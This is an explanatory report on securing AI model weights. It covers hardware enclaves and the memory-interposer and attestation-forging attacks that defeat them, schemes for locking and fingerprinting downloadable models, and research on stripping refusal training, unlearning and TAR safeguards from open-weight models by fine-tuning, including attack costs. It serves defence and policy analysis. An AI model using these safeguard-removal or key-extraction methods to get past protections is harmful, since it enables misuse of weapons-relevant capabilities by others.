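Chips in data centres now offer something close to that. Confidential computing means running a program in a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Intel's SGX, which PowerDVD used for Ultra HD discs, was an early version. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE makes the company that runs a chip, the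 company that secures it and the customer whose data it processes separate parties.

A developer could use a TEE to distribute a model as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the file.
2. The user's machine loads the approved program into a TEE. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never has.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
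4. The developer's server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this TEE can open.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE, runs the model and passes only its answers to the user.

Because large models run on AI chips, the protection has to cover those chips and the connections between them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the weights stay protected in the processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the links between chips. The paper also reports that the AI chip releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's previous generation, the H100, did not encrypt its memory or the direct links between several H100s. Outsiders have trouble checking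 such claims because Nvidia's system is proprietary and complicated (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct how it works).

Chip makers built these protections for cloud customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company. They did not design them to withstand physical attacks by someone who has the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a design that protects against the cloud company's software but assumes the company won't physically attack the hardware. That assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and guards its buildings. But when a developer sends encrypted weights to users' own machines, the users have the hardware, and they are the people the encryption is supposed to keep from getting the weights.

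### Breaking the hardware for less than $1,000

A computer's main memory sits on separate circuit boards that plug in near the processor. Someone with access to the machine can insert a small circuit, called an interposer, between the two and record or change the data passing through. Researchers published several attacks based on tampering with memory in 2025, and one in 2026 that needed no equipment at all:

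| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of equipment | Protection defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Theft of a root secret | 2026 | None (software only) | AMD's EPYC Milan processors |

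The figures for BadRAM and Battering RAM come from SecurityWeek. WireTap took less than 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The interposer is useful even though the memory is encrypted, because current server chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Suppose a program uses four bits of a secret number to choose one of 16 values in a table. An observer can't read the chosen value, but can see which of the 16 encrypted entries it matches, and so learns the four bits. Sixty-four such lookups would reveal a 256-bit number.

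*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) recovered the random number that an Intel processor uses to make a signature. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key, as Sony's mistake with the PlayStation 3 showed. One signature from a fully updated machine was enough to get its attestation key. Earlier work had put the price of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts.

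With the key, they could sign false attestation reports for any computer. They presented another machine's Nvidia attestation as their own, so that work they ran on an AI chip without protection appeared to be protected. They also obtained the master key shared by all the machines in Secret Network, a blockchain service, by attacking just one of them.

Encrypted weights would have the same weakness. The developer's server would receive a report that looked valid and send the key, and the attacker's program could then save the decrypted weights. As with Blu-ray films, revoking the stolen key afterwards would not lock that copy again.

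The makers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company does not promise to prevent such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Both replies are consistent with the companies' earlier descriptions of their products, and the researchers mainly criticize people who used the hardware without being able to trust whoever hosted it.

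Chuang and colleagues write that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The earlier version of SGX for PCs resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed every time the chip wrote to memory. But it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, too little for most language models. Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that server chips could support up to a terabyte.

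As a remedy, some services accept only machines that they can confirm are in a secure data centre. This suits a company that rents computing power, but it rules out the user's own device. If a developer applied the same rule to encrypted weights, the model would run only in approved data centres, which is close to keeping the weights on the developer's own servers.

Keeping processors in a guarded building does not stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys.

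A chip can still keep data secret from its owner. The Xbox One did so for more than 12 years because Microsoft designed it assuming that owners would tap the memory. An AI chip could use a similar design, but it would have to protect far more memory at far higher speeds.

### OML: open, monetizable and loyal models

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, set out what an ideal lock for a downloadable model would do. Several of them work for the Sentient Foundation, and the paper began as a research document for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency. OML stands for three properties:

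- Open-access: anyone can download the model and run it locally.
- Monetizable: the owner can charge for each use.
- Loyal: the model works properly only for uses that the owner has approved.

In this scheme, the user turns a question *x* into a short code *h*(*x*) and sends the code to the owner. If the owner approves, they use a secret key *k* to calculate a permission *p* = *σ*(*h*(*x*), *k*), which is valid only for that question. The user then gives both *x* and *p* to the model. The model should answer almost as well as the original if the permission is valid, and much worse if it isn't. The check should add little computation.

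The simplest version would check the permission and run the model only if the check succeeds. Anyone with the file could find the check and delete it, as hobbyists did with early copy protection. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model.

Their three theorems show how far this can go. The first is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers. The second is more hopeful, because indistinguishability obfuscation, if it existed for such models, would make a secure version possible. The third concerns people who pay for answers and use them to train a copy. They can succeed once the number of approved answers reaches about

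*N* = *C* × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

Here *d* measures how complicated the model is, *ε* is the error that the copier will accept, *δ* is the chance of failure and *C* is a constant. A copier who wants half the error needs four times as many answers. To prevent copying, the owner has to sell fewer than *N* answers, and this limit would be harder to enforce if customers pooled their purchases. For a large model, *N* could be enormous. The theorem also assumes that the copier can find the best-fitting model, which might cost as much as the original training.

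Cheng and colleagues describe four main ways to build such a lock:

| Method | When the check takes effect | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Before the answer | Almost none | No proof that a skilled person can't undo it |
| Trusted hardware | Before the answer | Moderate | Needs suitable chips and trust in their makers |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Before the user can read the answer | 1,000 to 100,000 times | Far too slow for large models |
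| Fingerprints (OML 1.0) | After the use | Almost none | Detects misuse but doesn't prevent it |

Their statement that suitable AI chips weren't commercially available is out of date. *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that by September 2025 Microsoft and Google offered H100 chips with confidential computing in their clouds. But customers rent those chips, and the 2025 attacks weaken the case for trusting a TEE on a machine at home.

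Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user could run the encrypted model, but only the owner could decrypt the answer. Unless the user could mask the answer, the owner would see it, which would undermine the privacy that OML promises but let the owner withhold a dangerous answer. With this encryption, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between about three hours and 12 days.

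The other methods have the opposite problem. If the code the user sends hides the question, the model's owner can decide whether to trust the user but cannot judge whether the question is dangerous. If the owner can see the question, the user loses privacy, which is one of the main reasons for running the model locally.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest combining methods, for example by protecting a small but essential part of the model with hardware and obfuscating the rest.

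OML 1.0, the part that has been built and tested, relies on fingerprints, which are secret questions that the owner has trained the model to answer in unusual ways. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, deposits money and promises to report every use. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the expected answer and the company hasn't reported the use, the company loses its deposit.

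If the company hides a fraction *α* of its uses and the inspectors ask *n* independent questions, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *α*)*ⁿ*

A company that hides 10% of its uses has only about a 0.5% chance of escaping 50 questions.

In the experiments, a model with about seven billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. At least half of the fingerprints typically survived ordinary fine-tuning. In workshop slides, Cheng (2025) reported 24,576 fingerprints in a model with eight billion weights, without measurable harm to its performance.

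These results support using fingerprints to collect fees from companies that offer a model publicly. Cheng calls OML 1.0 a version "without Loyalty", because it no longer requires permission before each use. The slides acknowledge that this may increase safety risks, that nobody will detect private use and that an owner cannot take back access after handing over the weights. They also argue that payment cannot make up for harm in the most dangerous cases, where even one harmful answer is unacceptable. Fingerprinting, the method that works today, therefore protects the owner's income, much as Microsoft's licence audits do.

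### Would the law protect the lock?

Section 1201 of the DMCA covers only locks on copyrighted works, such as the books, films, games and software listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024). Whether model weights are copyrighted works is unsettled. American copyright protects works by human authors, and an automatic process sets the values of the weights. A developer could answer that its engineers made creative choices about the training data and methods, but those choices don't determine the value of any particular weight. The program that decrypts and runs the model has a stronger claim to copyright, since people write software. Section 1201 might therefore cover a lock that guards both the program and the weights, even if it doesn't cover a lock on the weights alone.

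Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for people who study bias in generative AI. The exemption would also have let them share their methods and findings, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that supporters wanted it to cover research on other harmful outputs, such as sexually explicit ones.

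Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice in October 2024. She acknowledged that the research mattered, but said the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. A company can close a researcher's account whether or not the DMCA exists. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the Office saw too little evidence that section 1201 was deterring researchers.

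Some of the researchers' allies welcomed the reasoning. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office clarified that common techniques for testing AI models do not by themselves violate section 1201. If so, researchers who use those techniques don't need an exemption.

That reassurance may not extend to encrypted weights. The 2024 request mostly concerned models on companies' servers, which researchers test by sending them questions. Examining an encrypted model on one's own computer would require defeating the encryption first, which is much closer to what section 1201 forbids. The section's exceptions for encryption research and security testing might cover some of this work, but nobody has tested whether they apply to model weights. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

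If section 1201 applies, it would probably deter established companies from selling unlocking tools, as it did with DVDs. Anonymous programmers would face less legal risk than researchers who test safeguards and publish the results under their own names.

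## Safeguards trained into open-weight models

Developers who encrypt a model try to keep its weights away from users. A developer who publishes the weights has to put any protection into the weights themselves, because users can leave out everything else. Developers have three main ways of doing this:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests.
- Unlearning is further training that suppresses what a finished model knows about a dangerous subject.
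- Data filtering removes documents about that subject before training begins, so that the model never learns it.

### Locking the film or leaving it off the disc

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers mostly fine-tune a model on people's demonstrations and ratings of good answers. Refusing is therefore a behavior that fine-tuning creates and more fine-tuning can replace, sometimes by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, cites research in which common, harmless datasets weakened models' refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails could make it less safe without noticing, whereas people who crack a game's copy protection do so deliberately.

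Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless texts and shift it in an unrelated direction on dangerous ones, so that the model can no longer use its dangerous knowledge. But Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. The UK AI Security Institute says that training on dozens of examples can undo current methods in minutes.

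Refusal training and unlearning resemble a lock, because the developer delivers the dangerous knowledge along with something that blocks access to it. Data filtering is more like selling a disc without the film on it, so breaking the disc's locks would not give anyone the film.

A model with missing knowledge differs from an empty disc, though. Someone who has the missing texts can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning or include the texts in a prompt. The model may also fill some gaps by itself, whereas nobody can reconstruct a missing film from other films. Casper and colleagues describe research suggesting that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information, and they ask whether a model could acquire dangerous abilities from documents that a filter had correctly let through.

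A film studio knows exactly what its film contains, but the designer of a training-data filter has to decide which facts are dangerous. Filtering out those facts also prevents honest users from getting them from the model.

### How TAR rehearses an attack

The best-known attempt to make safeguards harder to remove is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Rishub Tamirisa and his co-authors described in 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One reason they gave for the work was that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so a company whose safeguards anyone can remove might be liable for the resulting harm.

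TAR borrows from meta-learning, a technique that usually looks for weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR looks for weights from which a model learns dangerous subjects slowly. Its training goes as follows:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. Make a temporary copy and attack it with 64 steps of fine-tuning on text about the dangerous subject. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.)
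3. Measure how much of the dangerous knowledge the attack recovered.
4. Work out how to change the original weights so that the attack would recover less.
5. Work out how to keep the model good at ordinary text.
6. Adjust the original weights in a way that balances the two aims, discard the attacked copy and repeat with new attacks.

For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and his co-authors repeated this 750 times. The training looks for the weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

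*a* × E[*L*_attack(attack(*θ*))] + *b* × *L*_ordinary(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. *L*_attack is small when the attacked copy still can't handle the dangerous subject. *L*_ordinary is small when the released model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to that of the model it started from. The numbers *a* and *b* set the importance of each aim. For biology and cybersecurity, *a* was 4 and *b* was 1.

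If a change to the weights would reduce *L*_attack by 0.2 and increase *L*_ordinary by 0.5, the sum would change by 4 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = −0.3. Training therefore moves in that direction, even though the model gets worse at ordinary text. A larger *b* would better preserve ordinary ability but make the model less resistant to attacks.

The choice of *L*_attack also mattered. An earlier approach had rewarded the defender for making the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible. When the TAR team tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. The team then rewarded the defender for making the attacked copy spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With that change, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

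### What TAR resisted and what it cost

The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. The team measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to dangerous information but don't contain that information. Each has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%. They ran up to 26 attacks on each subject, most of them 500 steps long and some unlike any used in training.

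| Subject | Score without protection | Lowest score of an earlier method after the attacks | TAR's score after the attacks | Points TAR lost on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 7.5 |

The scores after the attacks are averages. The attacks removed most of the effect of earlier methods, but TAR kept the model's scores close to chance in chemistry and cybersecurity and well below the original score in biology.

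The safeguard lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the protected subject by 10.6 points on average, from about 68% to 57%. A developer who released a model protected this way would probably lose users to rivals with no comparable safeguard, just as buyers preferred songs without DRM.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training and 63.9% of the time against the TAR version. The TAR version also scored lower on a conversation test, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

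Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning unlike the attacks used in its training, though they could fix particular weaknesses once they found them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent researchers later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and its abilities in other areas.

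Casper and colleagues write that people who design defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best result from outside testers is several hundred steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Copy protection has a similar history. Before others had tried to hack its mining limiter, Nvidia told the press that nobody could. Designers of any lock can test it only against the attacks they think of.

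### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and Casper's team came from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They suspected that defences added after training fail because they change the model very little. They quote an earlier study that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps, a wrapper that further fine-tuning can remove. If so, a model that had never learned a subject should be much harder to adapt for misuse in that subject.

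To test this, they trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same architecture and differed mainly in what they read. One read everything. For the others, the team filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon, in up to two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that an AI model had drawn up from scientific papers on dangerous biology. It flagged documents with at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training set.
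2. A small AI classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the program had flagged. The team still trained every model on the same amount of text. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the training computation.

The team tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Someone who knew no biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the team first removed the questions that other AI models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34–37%. In a stricter format, where the models could not compare the answers, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24–27%, which is about the level of guessing. Filtering barely changed scores on general knowledge.

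Next, the team attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, and the filtered models resisted throughout. The UK AI Security Institute's tenfold comparison comes from this test, since existing defences added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

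O'Brien and colleagues were open about the limits of these results:

- Their models were small and far less capable than other open-weight models of similar size.
- They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about a harmless substitute for weapons research.
- They designed the attacks themselves, and a better attack might have succeeded.
- Their filters removed many harmless documents, with effects that standard tests might miss.

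They also showed that filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complemented each other. But no model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right text to give the model could also read it without the model's help. This is partly reassuring, but a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can search the web does as well as one that has that knowledge.

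Filtering also appears to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic writing found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory procedure but not to insult someone. They also tried adding false documents about dangerous biology to mislead the model, but this didn't help and often raised its scores on the test questions.

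The wider evidence on filtering is mixed. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities and kept useful ones. However, Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and that it has worked poorly for narrow scientific topics. The results are hard to compare because companies rarely publish how much text they removed. Filtering may be hardest for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

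A filter's mistakes may also go unnoticed until the end of an expensive training run, and fixing them could mean training the model again. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, will need stricter filters.

### The cost of an attack and the cost of a model

The TAR team assumed that an attacker would not spend a large fraction of the computation needed to train the model, because anyone with that much could train their own model without safeguards. On this reasoning, removing an ideal safeguard would take about as much computation as training a new model. Removing current safeguards takes far less.

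Training one of the 6.9-billion-weight models took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. O'Brien and colleagues estimate computation by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens, so for the same model the cost is proportional to the amount of text:

| Work | Tokens | Share of the training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 550 billion | All of it |
| The 10,000-step attack | 305 million | About 1/1,800 |
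| A 500-step attack with batches of the same size | 15 million | About 1/36,000 |

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The team's filtering ran for about a day and a half on 80 of the earlier H100 chips. If all of those were in use throughout, the defence took roughly 85 times as many chip-hours as the attack. A developer only has to filter once, but tampering takes little compute even against the best available defence.

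The filtered models may withstand more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, since the team stopped testing there. But the team doesn't consider that a large number. Somebody who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Casper and colleagues say that an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that resist thousands of steps.

The missing text may be a bigger obstacle to attackers than the computation. WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and they contain only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons information. The real information would be harder to find, and people without expertise could not easily tell whether it was correct. O'Brien and colleagues think assembling it could cost tens of thousands of dollars, but they didn't test how good the data would need to be. This obstacle may shrink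 as other AI models get better at finding and summarising scientific papers.

### The state of tamper resistance in 2026

Tamper resistance remained unsolved in 2026. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had specially hardened, and found that none reliably kept its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues likewise concluded that it has so far been hard to make models robustly resist harmful fine-tuning.

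Part of the problem is that researchers have tested each defence differently. A safeguard that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another, and small changes to an attack's settings can reverse the result. Casper and colleagues listed 16 open technical problems, including how to choose a set of attacks that is thorough but practical to run. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on weak tests. Most technical reports on leading open-weight models contain no tampering tests.

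The problem may get worse as models grow. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Removing them from a small model reveals little, because the model contains little knowledge.

One proposal resembles the longest-lasting method of copy protection, which was to keep an essential part of the product where the customer couldn't copy it. Some researchers are trying to train models so that certain abilities sit in a separate module, which the developer can withhold from the public release. They have shown this only on a small scale. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could do something similar with a model it runs on its own servers, by filtering dangerous biology out of the model and then connecting it to a database on the subject when a trusted scientist needs it.

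### Altered models in circulation

People have stripped the safeguards from thousands of text models. No exact count exists, partly because anyone can rename and upload a model. Many people who download these models probably just want a chatbot that refuses less often.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite researchers who found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

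Repositories such as Hugging Face can remove models that break their rules, but they host so many models that violations are hard to find. Licences help little, because people who modify a model and upload it again often leave out the restrictions on its use.

Investigators can sometimes trace a copy to its original model. Statistical tests can show that two models share an ancestor, and a developer can hide an identifying pattern in the weights before release. Unlike the hidden marks in films, this pattern can't identify the person who made the altered copy, because everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file. People can also remove the pattern with some effort.

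The UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer can slow the spread of a model by withdrawing the official download, and can make the old version less attractive by releasing a safer and better one, although existing copies keep working.

### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Some developers have responded by testing what a model could do without its safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. They compared the result with other open and closed models to estimate how much danger the release would add. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

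The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing a crucial step before any open-weight release. Concordia AI and Z.AI also recommend it and advise developers to judge a model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They divide releases into three zones. A developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered versions. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, such as one for biological weapons, the developer should suspend the release.

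Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security companies test the model under controlled conditions, then sold access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Before publishing the weights, Z.AI could still have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

This approach avoids relying on safeguards that will probably fail, but its result depends on how good the company's testers are at attacking the model, and the company has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. Comparing a new model with those already available can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each of ten successive releases added 5% to the risk, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%.

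### Does a higher cost deter enough people?

Defenders of imperfect safeguards argue that most people who might misuse a model have little skill, money or patience, so a safeguard that takes a week of expert work to remove would stop nearly all of them, even if a few experts got through. Concordia AI and Z.AI also note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits the danger from those models mainly to well-resourced groups.

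The reply is the darknet argument, that one professional team can remove the safeguards for everybody else. Concordia AI and Z.AI make this argument themselves when they describe four kinds of user, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like a developer's. A model's size is also a weaker barrier than it seems, since people can rent powerful computers and others may offer an altered model as a service.

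The reply is strongest against refusal training because many people have harmless reasons to remove refusals. As in the first-break calculation, having many attackers can offset a large increase in difficulty.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is less vulnerable to one person breaking the protection for everyone, because few people have any reason to restore a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If someone removes the refusals from a filtered model and shares it, the shared model still lacks that knowledge. Filtering therefore separates hobbyists from the people a developer most needs to stop, much as Microsoft's Developer Mode separated Xbox owners who wanted to write software from those who wanted free games. An expert with the right data could still restore the knowledge and publish the model, but would have to be willing to help strangers build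 weapons.

Making attacks harder is therefore a much better justification for filtering than for refusal training or unlearning. But this justification depends on attackers being scarce, and the long period with few Denuvo cracks ended when someone found an easier method.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of a safeguard that only delays misuse also depends on how soon an equally capable model without that safeguard becomes available. Two 2025 papers, one by O'Brien and colleagues and one by Casper and colleagues, cited estimates that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues put the gap at only several months.

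When a company finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, that gap gives governments and other companies time to prepare for its misuse before an open model catches up. If the gap shrank from nine months to four, for example, a safeguard in the open model would have to hold for five months just to make up for the lost time. Researchers have needed only minutes or hours to undo most safeguards added after training, and the 17-hour attack on the filtered models was too short to show whether filtering could hold for months.

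Competition between open-weight developers shortens the delay further. If one company filters its training data and a rival releases an equally capable unfiltered model three months later, the first company's safeguard has delayed misuse by three months at most, however hard it is to remove. Filtering therefore achieves little unless most of the leading developers do it.

Unlike Denuvo's twelve weeks of protection, a few months' delay in the misuse of a model is valuable only if somebody uses that time to prepare, for example by getting DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences or by fixing the software flaws that closed models have already found.
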